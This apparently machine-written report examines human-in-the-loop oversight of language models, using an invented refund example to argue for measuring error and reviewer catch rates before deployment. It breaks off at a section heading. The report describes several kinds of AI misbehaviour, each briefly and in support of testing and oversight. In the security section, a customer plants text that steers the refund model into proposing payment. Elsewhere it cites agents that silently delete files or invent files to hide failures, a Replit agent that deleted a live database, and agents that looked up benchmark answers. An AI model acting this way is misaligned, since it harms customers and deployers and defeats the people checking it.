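# What must be known about an AI model before it is deployed with a human in the loop

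## What a human in the loop is, and the terms used here

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, correct or reject the output of an automated system before it takes effect. Organisations use this arrangement when they give a language model work that people used to do alone, such as handling insurance claims, sorting cases or running commands on a computer. The model does most of the work and a member of staff checks it. Many researchers now doubt that this check is enough. They think an organisation must first find out how often the model is wrong and how easily an outsider can manipulate it, and must tell the people who work with it where it fails.

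Keeping a human in the loop is common. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, nearly all practitioners agreed that it is the current default, and many expected to loosen it later. One wanted to start with people in the loop and gradually remove them as confidence in the system grew. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports figures from Pan and colleagues, who studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

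### From advice to action

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue or answer text. A chatbot built on one returns a single answer to each query. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. It chooses each step based on the result of the previous one.

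A wrong answer given as advice does harm only if somebody acts on it, and that person has a chance to notice the error first. If software carries out the output instead, the error can move money or delete a file without that check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes a range of delegated authority, from recommendation through reversible action under approval to direct action. A system's place on that range is a poor guide to how capable its model is, since an organisation can give a weak model broad credentials and a strong one none.

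Zhu and Cai judge the whole configured system: the model, the harness (the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and permissions), and the environment in which it acts. They point to coding agents whose performance changed with the interface although the model stayed the same. A company that buys a well-tested model and builds its own system around it therefore has a system that is partly untested.

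Advice and action are harder to separate in practice than on paper. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool called HART that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but they frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it acted by itself when staff rely heavily on its suggestions. In this report, "automated function" means a defined piece of work in which a model's output leads to a decision or an action, with or without a person in between.

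### An invented example: the refund function

In this invented example, a retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. For each one, a language model reads the customer's message and the order record, then proposes to pay, to refuse or to pass the case on. A clerk sees every proposal, and nothing happens until the clerk approves it. The model gets 2% of its proposals wrong, or 200 a month. The retailer will accept at most 20 wrong decisions a month after the clerk's review.

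The error rate is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong before any review, here 2%. The catch rate is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer stops. A clerk who stops 150 of the 200 wrong proposals has a catch rate of 75% and lets 50 wrong decisions through, on the generous assumption that the clerk never turns a correct proposal into a wrong decision. The retailer can measure the error rate without the clerk, but has to watch a clerk at work to learn the catch rate.

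### In, on and out of the loop

The refund clerk is in the loop because no refund goes out without their approval. Suppose the retailer changes one setting, so that each proposed refund takes effect after an hour unless the clerk cancels it. The clerk has the same desk and screen but is now on the loop, which means the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If the clerk goes to lunch, refunds still go out, whereas before the change they would have waited in a queue.

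Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two roles causally. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process produces no decision without their contribution, while a person on the loop is a switch, because they can stop or change a process that would otherwise finish on its own. An influential scale of automation puts approval at level 5 and a limited time to veto at level 6, as if the second were only slightly more automatic than the first. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between those levels, and the lunch break example suggests they are right.

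A supervisor on the loop may watch live and intervene before a decision takes effect, or may review decisions afterwards. Reviewing refunds that have already been paid can only improve future decisions. Baum and Laux also count a person as on the loop if they set limits beforehand, such as a maximum payment, and can revise them later. Their example is emergency braking in a car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, although a person can still adjust the distance at which it triggers.

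When a human is out of the loop, the system observes and acts without anyone's approval or supervision. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) matches these arrangements to the time available. Requiring human approval suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Leaving people out may suit a craft that cannot communicate regularly with an operator.

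Not everyone uses the term this way. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies "human in the loop" to systems in which the AI drives decisions and people intervene selectively, which is closer to what Baum and Laux call "on the loop". Anyone who sees the term in a sales brochure would therefore do well to ask what the system does if the person takes no action.

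### Where the idea came from

The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a control circuit in which sensors send readings to a controller, the controller drives a motor, and the sensors measure the effect. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote underwater vehicles and their manipulators, including semi-autonomous ones that a person supervises. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes Sheridan's definition of supervisory control, in which the computer closes the control loop itself while the operator programs it from time to time and continually receives information.

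*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process plants, with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge found that designers automated what they could and left operators an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. Operators had to monitor the automatic system, and take over or call for help when it went wrong.

Military writers also applied these terms to weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished weapons that fire only on a human command, weapons whose operator can override them, and weapons that select targets and fire with no human input. The report quotes the US Air Force's expectation that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". It cautions against trusting these labels because the operator of one system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells has about half a second to override it. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon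 as fully autonomous if the person nominally on the loop supervises too little to matter.

In machine learning, the humans in the loop teach the system but do not authorise its actions. They label the examples from which a model learns, or help to train a spam filter by marking emails as spam. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the three traditions have now converged on the user of an AI agent, who must prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as with weapons, while developers may use the user's responses to train the model further.

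Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the loop metaphor should be dropped, because most deployed decision systems lack the return path of a control loop. When the refund clerk rejects a proposal, a payment stops, but the model learns nothing unless someone has built a way for it to do so. Wilson and colleagues accept the phrase "human in the loop" for systems that do learn from human feedback, though they add that such learning loops do not exist to provide oversight. For other systems, they argue, the phrase reassures people without specifying what the human does. The complaint is fair, but the phrase is too well established to drop, and Baum and Laux's causal test preserves what is useful in it.

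The test shows only where a person stands in the process, not whether they do any good there. A clerk who approves all 10,000 proposals by reflex is in the loop by definition, since no refund is issued until the clerk clicks. Baum and Laux say that such rubber-stamping is not oversight, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better.

### Provider, deployer, reviewer and the person affected

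The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies a model or AI system. The deployer uses the system in its own work. In the example, an AI company is the provider, the retailer is the deployer, and the customer is the person affected. The clerk is the reviewer, the person who checks the model's outputs. The EDPS calls this person the "operator".

It helps to distinguish these parties because each knows something different. The provider has tested the model but has not seen this retailer's refund requests. The retailer has the requests but usually knows little about how the provider trained the model. The clerk sees one case at a time and may never hear how it turned out. The customer sees a refusal and may not know that a model was involved. Zhu and Cai separate affected people from everyone who delegates or operates, because affected people bear consequences they never agreed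 to and so need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy.

One person can hold more than one of these positions. A programmer who asks an agent to repair code, and then approves its commands one by one, is both user and reviewer. The refund clerk has a milder form of the same difficulty. The process cannot run without the clerk, so the clerk is part of what they are supposed to check. Baum and Laux warn that this reduces a reviewer's critical distance.

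### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) takes this distinction from Lee and See and applies it to language models. One can change without the other. Experiments cited in that paper found that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, partly because these were easy to reach and let them ask questions anonymously. Interviews with students do not show how clerks behave, but a clerk with forty cases waiting at the end of the day might approve a model's proposals despite thinking the model is poor.

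*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) explains that trustworthiness is a property of the system, not of the person looking at it. People can fail to trust a system that deserves it, or trust one that doesn't. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of conference papers, describes a move among some researchers towards a wider sense, in which trustworthiness is embedded in institutions and also depends on who is accountable when things go wrong. The narrower sense is easier to test, and it leaves the retailer's complaints desk as a separate question.

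A deployer should want appropriate reliance, which means that the reviewer accepts the model's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that rising trust or reliance does not reveal whether people were agreeing with correct suggestions or incorrect ones. In the refund example, a clerk who rejected 200 proposals a month, exactly as many as are wrong, but picked them at random would have a 98% approval rate, the same as a clerk who made no mistakes. On average, only 4 of the 200 rejected proposals would be wrong, so the clerk would approve 196 wrong proposals and reject 196 sound ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong, is one form of inappropriate reliance.

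### Reliability, security and safety

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under stated conditions of use. A model's accuracy can depend heavily on those conditions. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models for heating and cooling, describes a model that detects faults in air-handling units. Further training on examples raised its accuracy on a standard benchmark from 29.5% to nearly 100%, and the improvement carried over to air-handling units it had not been trained on. The model needed separate training for chillers and other classes of equipment, so the figure of nearly 100% applies only to air-handling units.

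Zhu and Cai stress that a system that sometimes completes a task can look much worse when it has to succeed every time. A single good demonstration shows that the refund model can read one awkward message, but not whether it will read the other 9,999 correctly.

Security is the protection of the system, and of what it can reach, against people who want to misuse it or make it fail. A system can be reliable without being secure. Suppose the refund model is right in 98% of ordinary cases, but a customer adds a line to a message saying that staff have already verified the claim and that the model must propose full payment. If the model follows that line, the customer has carried out a prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. A test that used only honest messages would not have exposed this weakness.

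A system can also be secure but unsafe. The EDPS recounts that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, suggested unsafe or incorrect ones in a number of cases, particularly for rare cancers and unusual patients, on which its training had been inadequate. Even perfect security would not have prevented this, since no one had broken into the system.

Safety concerns the harm that results from using a system, whatever the cause. Human Rights Watch observes that a defensive weapon can destroy an incoming rocket, as its designers intended, and still injure civilians with the shrapnel. The weapon is reliable, but the result is unsafe. Failure can also be harmless. If the refund software cannot open half the messages and passes them to staff to decide in the old way, it automates poorly, but customers face a delay at worst.

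## The argument for establishing reliability and security first

An organisation that puts a reviewer behind a language model usually expects the reviewer to make up for the model's mistakes. The trouble is that nobody can say how much a reviewer makes up for until they know how often the model fails, in what ways, and what an attacker could make it do. Parts of this argument are more than forty years old and come from the control rooms of process plants. It runs as follows:

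1. The number of wrong decisions that get through depends on the number of cases, the model's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate.
2. The catch rate is not fixed. It changes with the volume of work, with how rare errors are, and with whether the reviewer knows where the model fails.
3. Some failures do not show in what the reviewer sees, and some do damage that nobody can undo.
4. Attackers choose what they send, so an average error rate does not describe attacks.
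5. Therefore nobody can estimate how much protection the reviewer gives until they know how reliable and how secure the system is.

### How many errors get through

The first premise is arithmetic:

wrong decisions that get through = cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In the refund example, a clerk with a catch rate of 80% lets through 40 of the month's 200 wrong proposals, and one with a catch rate of 15% lets through 170. Rearranging the formula shows that, to keep the number let through within the retailer's limit of 20, the error rate can be at most 20 ÷ (10,000 × (1 − catch rate)).

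| Catch rate | Wrong decisions a month at a 2% error rate | Highest error rate that keeps to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 2% |
| 80% | 40 | 1% |
| 50% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 15% | 170 | about 0.24% |
| No review | 200 | 0.2% |

The last two rows are nearly the same. A model that errs in 0.2% of cases would meet the retailer's limit with nobody checking it, and adding a clerk who catches 15% of errors raises the allowable error rate only to 0.24%. The model the retailer has would meet the limit only if the clerk caught nine errors in ten.

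The formula leaves out correct proposals that the clerk overturns by mistake. The refund model gets 9,800 proposals right each month. A clerk who wrongly overturned one in 200 of those would add 49 wrong decisions, more than the 40 errors that a clerk with an 80% catch rate would miss.

### Why the catch rate moves

A retailer can't use a typical catch rate in the formula, because the rate depends on the person, the job and the conditions, and automation changes the job.

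Volume is the most obvious influence. A clerk who spends one minute on each of the 10,000 requests needs about 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job with no breaks. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). Programmers who supervise coding agents face a similar problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes how a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of approval requests, one for each file change or command, while the programmer is trying to do other work.

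Rare errors are hard to catch for a different reason. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance that found even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants that wanted to keep operators alert made them write down instrument readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit doesn't transfer directly to a refund clerk, who has to act on every case instead of watching a display. The remark about writing down numbers seems closer to a clerk who clicks "approve" several hundred times a day.

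If people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, a better model may protect customers less than its error rate suggests. Suppose the retailer's supplier halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, and the clerk, who now sees half as many mistakes, becomes less careful and catches 60% of them instead of 80%. The model makes 100 errors instead of 200, but 40 still get through, as many as before. How much real reviewers relax must be measured, but a catch rate found with one model may be wrong for its successor.

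A reviewer also does better knowing where errors are likely. Suppose 150 of the 200 wrong proposals concern orders partly paid for with a gift card, and the retailer gets 500 such orders a month. Then three in ten proposals about gift-card orders are wrong, compared with about one in 190 of the rest. A clerk who knows this can read those 500 slowly and the others quickly, instead of spreading the same effort evenly over all 10,000. But the retailer can only tell the clerk about gift cards if somebody has tested the model and sorted its errors by type.

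The catch rate may also fall over the years. Bainbridge observed that skills fade without practice, and worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would never acquire. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and make the stronger claim that overseeing itself erodes the skills it requires. They cite studies that link prolonged use of AI to weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance, though some of this evidence is preliminary. A clerk who decided refunds for ten years before the model arrived is likely to spot mistakes that a new recruit, trained only to check the model, will miss.

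### Failures that the reviewer cannot see or undo

A reviewer can stop an error only if there is some sign of it in what they see. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Reading the same instruments more carefully would have led them to the same mistake.

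The refund clerk could face a small version of this if, to save time, the screen showed a summary written by the model instead of the customer's message. If the summary left out that the parcel arrived broken, the proposal to refuse a refund would look correct. If 60 of the 200 wrong proposals look correct on screen for reasons like this, even a careful clerk will miss those 60, so the catch rate cannot exceed 70%.

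Agents make such failures more likely because a person sees only part of what they do. Mitchell and colleagues point to agents that silently edit or delete files, or that hide a failure by making up a file or substituting another source for one they could not reach. Bainbridge saw a similar problem in ordinary control systems, where an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that operators notice nothing until the fault is beyond control. She advised building automatic systems that fail obviously.

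Other failures become visible only after the damage is done. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company that sells programming tools, deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to settings that let the agent write to live systems during what was supposed to be development work. A person who reviewed the agent's actions afterwards could not have reversed the loss.

Bainbridge concluded that a process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if nobody can provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Mistakes with refunds are easier to correct, since a retailer can still pay a customer whom it wrongly refused, provided that the customer complains. The same clerk with the same catch rate would be a much less adequate check on an agent with permission to delete customer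 accounts.

### Attackers choose the cases

An error rate of 2% averaged over ordinary customer requests does not apply to requests from a fraudster. Suppose a fraudster finds a prompt injection that makes the model propose payment nine times out of ten, and submits 300 false claims containing it in a month. That adds 270 wrong proposals. With a catch rate of 80%, 54 of them get through, on top of the usual 40.

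Even this is probably too hopeful, because it assumes that the clerk catches fraud as often as honest mistakes. A fraudster can make a claim look ordinary to both the model and the clerk, and can reword it and try again if it fails. Unlike accuracy tests, attack tests measure how bad the results can get when people deliberately try to manipulate the system.

Putting a second model in front of the clerk helps less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can manipulate one language model with planted text may be able to manipulate a second the same way. They add that models trained as judges lose accuracy on material unlike their training examples. A narrow check by ordinary software, such as a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid, cannot be manipulated through the wording of a customer's message.

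### From the premises to the conclusion

The retailer cannot find the clerk's catch rate without knowing which of the model's proposals are wrong, so it has to measure the model's error rate first. It could skip both measurements and have experts decide a sample of cases afresh, to count the wrong decisions that remain after the clerk has finished. But the experts' answers would also show which of the model's proposals were wrong, so the retailer would get the error rate for almost no extra work. And a count of wrong decisions taken in a month without fraud would not show how many to expect in a month with fraud.

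*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives the fullest statement of this position. It surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and finds two flaws. First, the policies rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require. Second, this assumption makes it seem acceptable for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. The person in the loop creates a false sense of security, and the vendor and the agency escape responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

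Some of the policies restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency could avoid the restriction by adding somebody who approves everything, and Green considers the protection superficial. When an algorithm is not good enough to use, Green wants the agency to improve it or stop using it, and does not accept a human overseer as a substitute.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before it adopts one. The justification would include tests of whether the algorithm is trustworthy and evidence that people can oversee it as the agency intends. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. Public approval applies only to government, since a retailer has no electorate, but a business could also be required to justify an algorithm before using it. Green's evidence largely predates language models that act through tools, so we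 should be cautious about how large the problem of human oversight is for these agents, though they give a reviewer more to check than a single risk score does.

### The case for relying on people

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, draw a different conclusion from the same facts. Language models invent things and misread vague instructions, so organisations should not let them act alone. A model becomes usable when a person corrects its inventions as they appear, supplies missing context and clarifies what the task was meant to achieve. On this view, a model's unreliability is the reason to have a human in the loop, and it is a mistake to wait until the model is reliable before deploying it with one.

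Engineers have long built dependable systems out of undependable parts. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, mention noisy sensors, and programs that run in several versions so that a majority can outvote a faulty one. They also report an older experiment in which GPT-4, released in 2023, planned how to rearrange a set of blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When a separate program checked each plan and returned the invalid ones for revision, the number rose to 88.

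Wang and colleagues add that even better models will need human input, because no model can work out information that only the user has, such as which risks the user would tolerate. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask people for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. They also examined 21 agent products on the market in April 2026 and found that all of them kept people involved in security in some form, with 15 asking for approval of individual actions. They interpret this as large-scale validation, but it is better evidence of what companies consider prudent than of what works, especially since the same paper calls current human participation "broken".

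In the second half of the blocks experiment, GPT-4 judged the plans in place of the checking program. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, catching about 16%, and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 38 (41%) were invalid, compared with 45% with no check. Newer models would no doubt do better, but the comparison shows how much depends on the checker. An imperfect planner was usable when a program tested every plan against the rules, but GPT-4's checks barely improved on having none, because it approved almost everything. People who check a language model's work fall somewhere between these two, and the retailer needs to find out where.

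Zou and colleagues' own formula supports the same conclusion. They define the usefulness of a system as U = V × S − C<sub>h</sub> − C<sub>e</sub>, where V is the value of each successful task, S the success rate, C<sub>h</sub> the cost of the people involved and C<sub>e</sub> the cost of errors. The best amount of human involvement is the amount that maximises U. Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the retailer £100 and a minute of a clerk's time costs 30p, so that reviewing all 10,000 requests costs £3,000. A clerk with a catch rate of 80% stops 160 of the 200 errors and saves £16,000. A clerk with a catch rate of 15% stops 30 and saves £3,000, the same as the review costs. Whether the formula favours using the clerk therefore depends on the model's error rate and the clerk's catch rate, neither of which it provides.

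Zou and colleagues mainly argue against full autonomy, and they call for continuous evaluation once a system is in use. They also criticize existing tests for measuring the agent but not the burden on the person, which can make it unclear whether the agent or the person is the weak point. This criticism is consistent with the case for testing first.

Part of their position still holds, because a human in the loop can do two different jobs. When an agent asks the clerk which of two orders a customer means, the clerk is supplying a fact, so the catch rate is irrelevant. The catch rate matters when the clerk inspects finished proposals, and the argument for testing first applies to that job. Organisations that say they have a human in the loop often mean both jobs, but good results from asking people for information do not show that people are good at inspecting.

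### Who answers for the errors

Zou and colleagues also claim that a person in the loop makes accountability clearer, since an organisation can often name the operator or supervisor as the responsible party. Elish worries that this person becomes a "moral crumple zone", a term taken from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator in this position takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology rather than a human being.

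After Three Mile Island, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic faults, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but they were working with misleading instruments, in a plant whose managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble started and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

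Elish bases the concept on a few famous accidents, which show a pattern but not how common it is. The refund function could fit that pattern. Every wrong refund has been approved by a clerk who had a minute to decide and no list of the model's weak points. If 170 go wrong in a month, a manager could blame the clerk for carelessness even though the retailer never checked whether anyone could do the job. Naming a responsible person is informative only if that person could have prevented the error.

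### A general-purpose model has too many uses to test

Mitchell and colleagues share many of these worries about reviewers, but they are sceptical about testing as well. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or every way it might fail. Testing work that takes many steps also costs much more than testing single answers, and Mitchell and colleagues think most deployers could not afford reliable coverage. They conclude that people must supervise agents while they run.

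This is right about general-purpose models, but the retailer is deploying a model only to propose refunds from a message and an order record. Samani and Atkeson note that a test estimates reliability only for inputs like those in the test, and advise testing on inputs that resemble the ones the system will receive. This is possible for a defined function, and the retailer has thousands of past messages and order records to test on.

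The objection is stronger when an agent has broad access to a company's computers and a loosely worded task. In that case, the organisation can narrow the agent's function. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent read files in one project folder and nowhere else, which software can check instantly and without interpretation. The organisation then doesn't have to test what the agent would do with payroll files. If an organisation can neither test a use nor restrict it, it doesn't know what its reviewer will have to catch, even if it supervises the agent while it runs.

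### Some limits appear only in use

Past requests don't include next year's products or frauds. Samani and Atkeson accept this and propose changing how much a system relies on a model as evidence accumulates. A retailer could begin by checking every proposal closely, then check fewer in the categories where the model has done well, and go back to checking all of them if results get worse.

This works only if the evidence is sound, and a log of the clerk's rejections is poor evidence. A clerk who catches 15% of wrong proposals rejects 30 of them a month. A manager who took the log as a list of the model's errors would conclude that the error rate was 0.3%, when it is 2%. Worse, if the clerk tires and the catch rate drops from 80% to 15%, recorded errors fall from 160 to 30 a month, and the model appears to have improved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training a model on approvals like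 the clerk's may favour output that is easy to approve over output that is right.

Samani and Atkeson therefore want a record of each contribution as the model produced it, before anyone has acted on it, and a trustworthy reference to compare it with. For the retailer, that means having a second person decide a sample of requests without seeing the model's proposal or the clerk's decision. The initial tests give the retailer a starting figure to compare later results with. Without that figure, it will not know how closely to check the model's work in the first month, when it knows least about the model. The retailer can learn more once the model is in use, which is a good reason to keep measuring.

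### People working alone also make mistakes

Before the retailer deployed the model, clerks decided refunds by themselves and presumably got some wrong. If they erred in 3% of cases, or 300 a month, then even the weak arrangement that lets 170 errors through is an improvement. Rejecting it for missing a target of 20 errors would hold the model to a standard that the retailer's own staff never met.

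This is a strong objection to comparing a system with perfection. The system should be compared with whatever the organisation does now, and 20 may be the wrong limit. But the organisation has to measure the clerks' rate to know that it is 3%, and measure the combined process to know that it does better. A person working with a system can even do worse than a person alone. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance lowered performance, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

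A model and a team of clerks with the same error rate can also make different kinds of errors. Ten clerks tend to make different mistakes, while a model that misreads gift-card orders will misread them the same way every time. A fraudster who finds a sentence that fools the model can use it on every request.

Bainbridge identified a further difficulty in 1983 that applies if the model is better than the clerks. When designers automate a decision because human judgement is not good enough, then ask a human to judge whether the computer's decision is acceptable, it is unclear whose decision should stand. In her words, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." A clerk who is right less often than the model will sometimes overturn good proposals, but can still be useful when they have information the model lacks, such as what a customer said on the phone. Evidence that people err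 therefore weakens the case for insisting on a perfect model, but also the case for relying on a person to correct it.

### Testing delays the benefits

Testing delays deployment. If clerks alone make 300 wrong decisions a month and the model with a good reviewer would let through 40, each month of delay results in 260 wrong decisions that the retailer could have avoided. Customers also wait longer for their money. Advocates of testing tend to overlook these harms and count only those that a bad system would cause.

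Delaying deployment means losing some savings, but how much depends on the disputed numbers. With a catch rate of 15%, the monthly saving falls from 260 to 130, and a successful fraud of the kind described above, with 270 extra wrong proposals, would turn it into a loss. To keep the delay short, the retailer can first test the model on past requests whose correct outcome it knows, while clerks carry on as before, and then try it on a small share of live cases. The amount of testing should also depend on the stakes. A model that only sorts requests into queues, where a mistake delays a customer by an hour, needs less testing than one that pays out money.

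Reviewing also takes time. Zou and colleagues respond to a complaint about this kind of delay by proposing that the system handle many steps itself and involve people only at critical points. The plan is reasonable, but somebody has to choose those points. For the refund function, they might be the gift-card orders, but the retailer would need to have tested the model to know that.

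## How to establish that the model is reliable at the task

The refund example relies on the assumption that the model gets 2% of its proposals wrong. A real retailer would have to measure the error rate. It would define a single piece of work and what counts as a failure, grade failures by the harm they do, and describe the mix of requests it receives. It would then choose somebody to judge the model's proposals, draw a sample of requests, and calculate the highest plausible error rate given the results. Software engineers worked out most of this procedure decades before language models existed.

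### Why a benchmark score does not answer the question

A high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which developers compare models, is weak evidence of how often a model will fail when a particular company uses it. Zhao (2026) explains why in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* by distinguishing two kinds of software testing. Debug testing looks for faults to fix, so testers deliberately pick hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and checks whether it fails rarely enough. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner does badly, and acceptance testing to the driving exam. Benchmarks made of difficult tasks are closer to debug testing.

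The number of faults that testers find is also a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every fifty years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Somebody who spends a week writing bizarre refund requests might find thirty ways to confuse the model and still not know how many of next month's 10,000 requests it will get wrong.

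Benchmarks also contain mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on τ-bench, which resembles the refund function in that agents talk to simulated customers, change bookings and issue refunds. They left out 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in them. They also used GAIA, which sets general tasks that require browsing the web and handling files. According to the same group's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, published at Princeton, some agents looked up GAIA's answers in public copies online, and the answers were also in a folder that agents could open. The group has since blocked both routes. A retailer could likewise expose the answers by testing its model on old order records that still show whether a clerk paid the refund.

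Zhao accepts a benchmark as evidence if its tasks match the intended use or if somebody can justify the connection, but benchmarks seldom meet either condition. Of the 66 studies of language models for heating and cooling that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, only four included evidence from a pilot, and the reviewers rated none ready for industry to adopt.

### Defining the task and its failures

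The retailer cares about refund requests, so the unit of work should be one refund request. If the model sends a message asking for a photograph and then proposes to pay, those two outputs count as one unit. Counting each output separately would make the error rate look lower, because messages asking for a photograph are hard to get wrong.

The retailer should also count the requests that the model passes to a person separately from its successes and failures, and set a limit based on how many it can handle. Counting them as failures would penalise the model for being cautious, while counting them as successes would give a perfect score to a model that passed all 10,000 to a person. A single accuracy figure would also have hidden part of what Zhou and colleagues found in several families of models, in research described by Zhao. Models trained to follow instructions were right more often,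 but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible.

Some failures also matter more than others. Paying £30 to somebody who missed the deadline by a day is a small loss. Refusing a customer who has a legal right to the money is worse, and revealing another customer's address is worse still. The retailer can set a separate limit on the failure rate for each grade of severity, such as 1% for small losses and 0.1% for serious failures. It has to write down these grades, with examples, before the test, because people who already know the results will be tempted to call an awkward failure minor.

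### The operational profile

The operational profile is the mix of cases a system meets in use, with how often each occurs. It appears in a formula that Zhao takes from the engineering of safety equipment, where a "demand" is an occasion on which the equipment has to work:

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) × O(x)

Here x is a kind of case, P(x) is the share of all cases of that kind, and O(x) is 1 if the system fails on it and 0 otherwise. The symbol Σ means to add up the results for every kind of case. A language model may fail on a case one day and handle it correctly the next, so for such a model, O(x) is the share of attempts that fail.

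As before, gift-card orders make up 5% of requests, and the model gets 30% of them wrong and about 0.53% of the rest. The formula gives an overall error rate of 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.0053, or 2%. If gift-card orders rise to 15% of requests in January, after people have spent the gift cards they got for Christmas, the error rate becomes 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.0053, or nearly 5%. The same model then makes about 495 errors in 10,000 requests instead of 200. Zhao cites a similar calculation for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on a harder set. A user who asked nine easier questions for every harder one would see about 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%.

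The retailer can estimate its profile from a year of past requests. It can test some kinds of request more heavily than they occur in practice, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose it tests 500 gift-card orders and 500 other requests, to learn more about the orders on which the model fails more often. It would expect about 153 failures, a rate of 15%, but weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real requests brings the estimate back to 2%. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of request that the sample leaves out. If the retailer tests only requests written in English, it learns nothing about how well the model handles requests in Polish.

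A model's accuracy can also depend on how a question is worded or laid out. Zhao cites tests of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, whose accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts of the same question. That gap is probably extreme, but it is a good reason to test on messages that customers actually sent, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, rather than on tidy versions written by staff.

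Rabanser and colleagues doubt that engineers can apply this approach to agents in general. An agent may meet any web page, tool or instruction, so there is no fixed mix of cases from which to calculate a failure rate. Zhao thinks the concepts still hold but the modelling gets harder, and leaves complete agent systems to future research. The disagreement hardly matters for the refund function, because every case arrives as a message and an order record. Rabanser and colleagues are more clearly right about an agent that can do anything on an employee's computer.

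### Deciding which proposals are wrong

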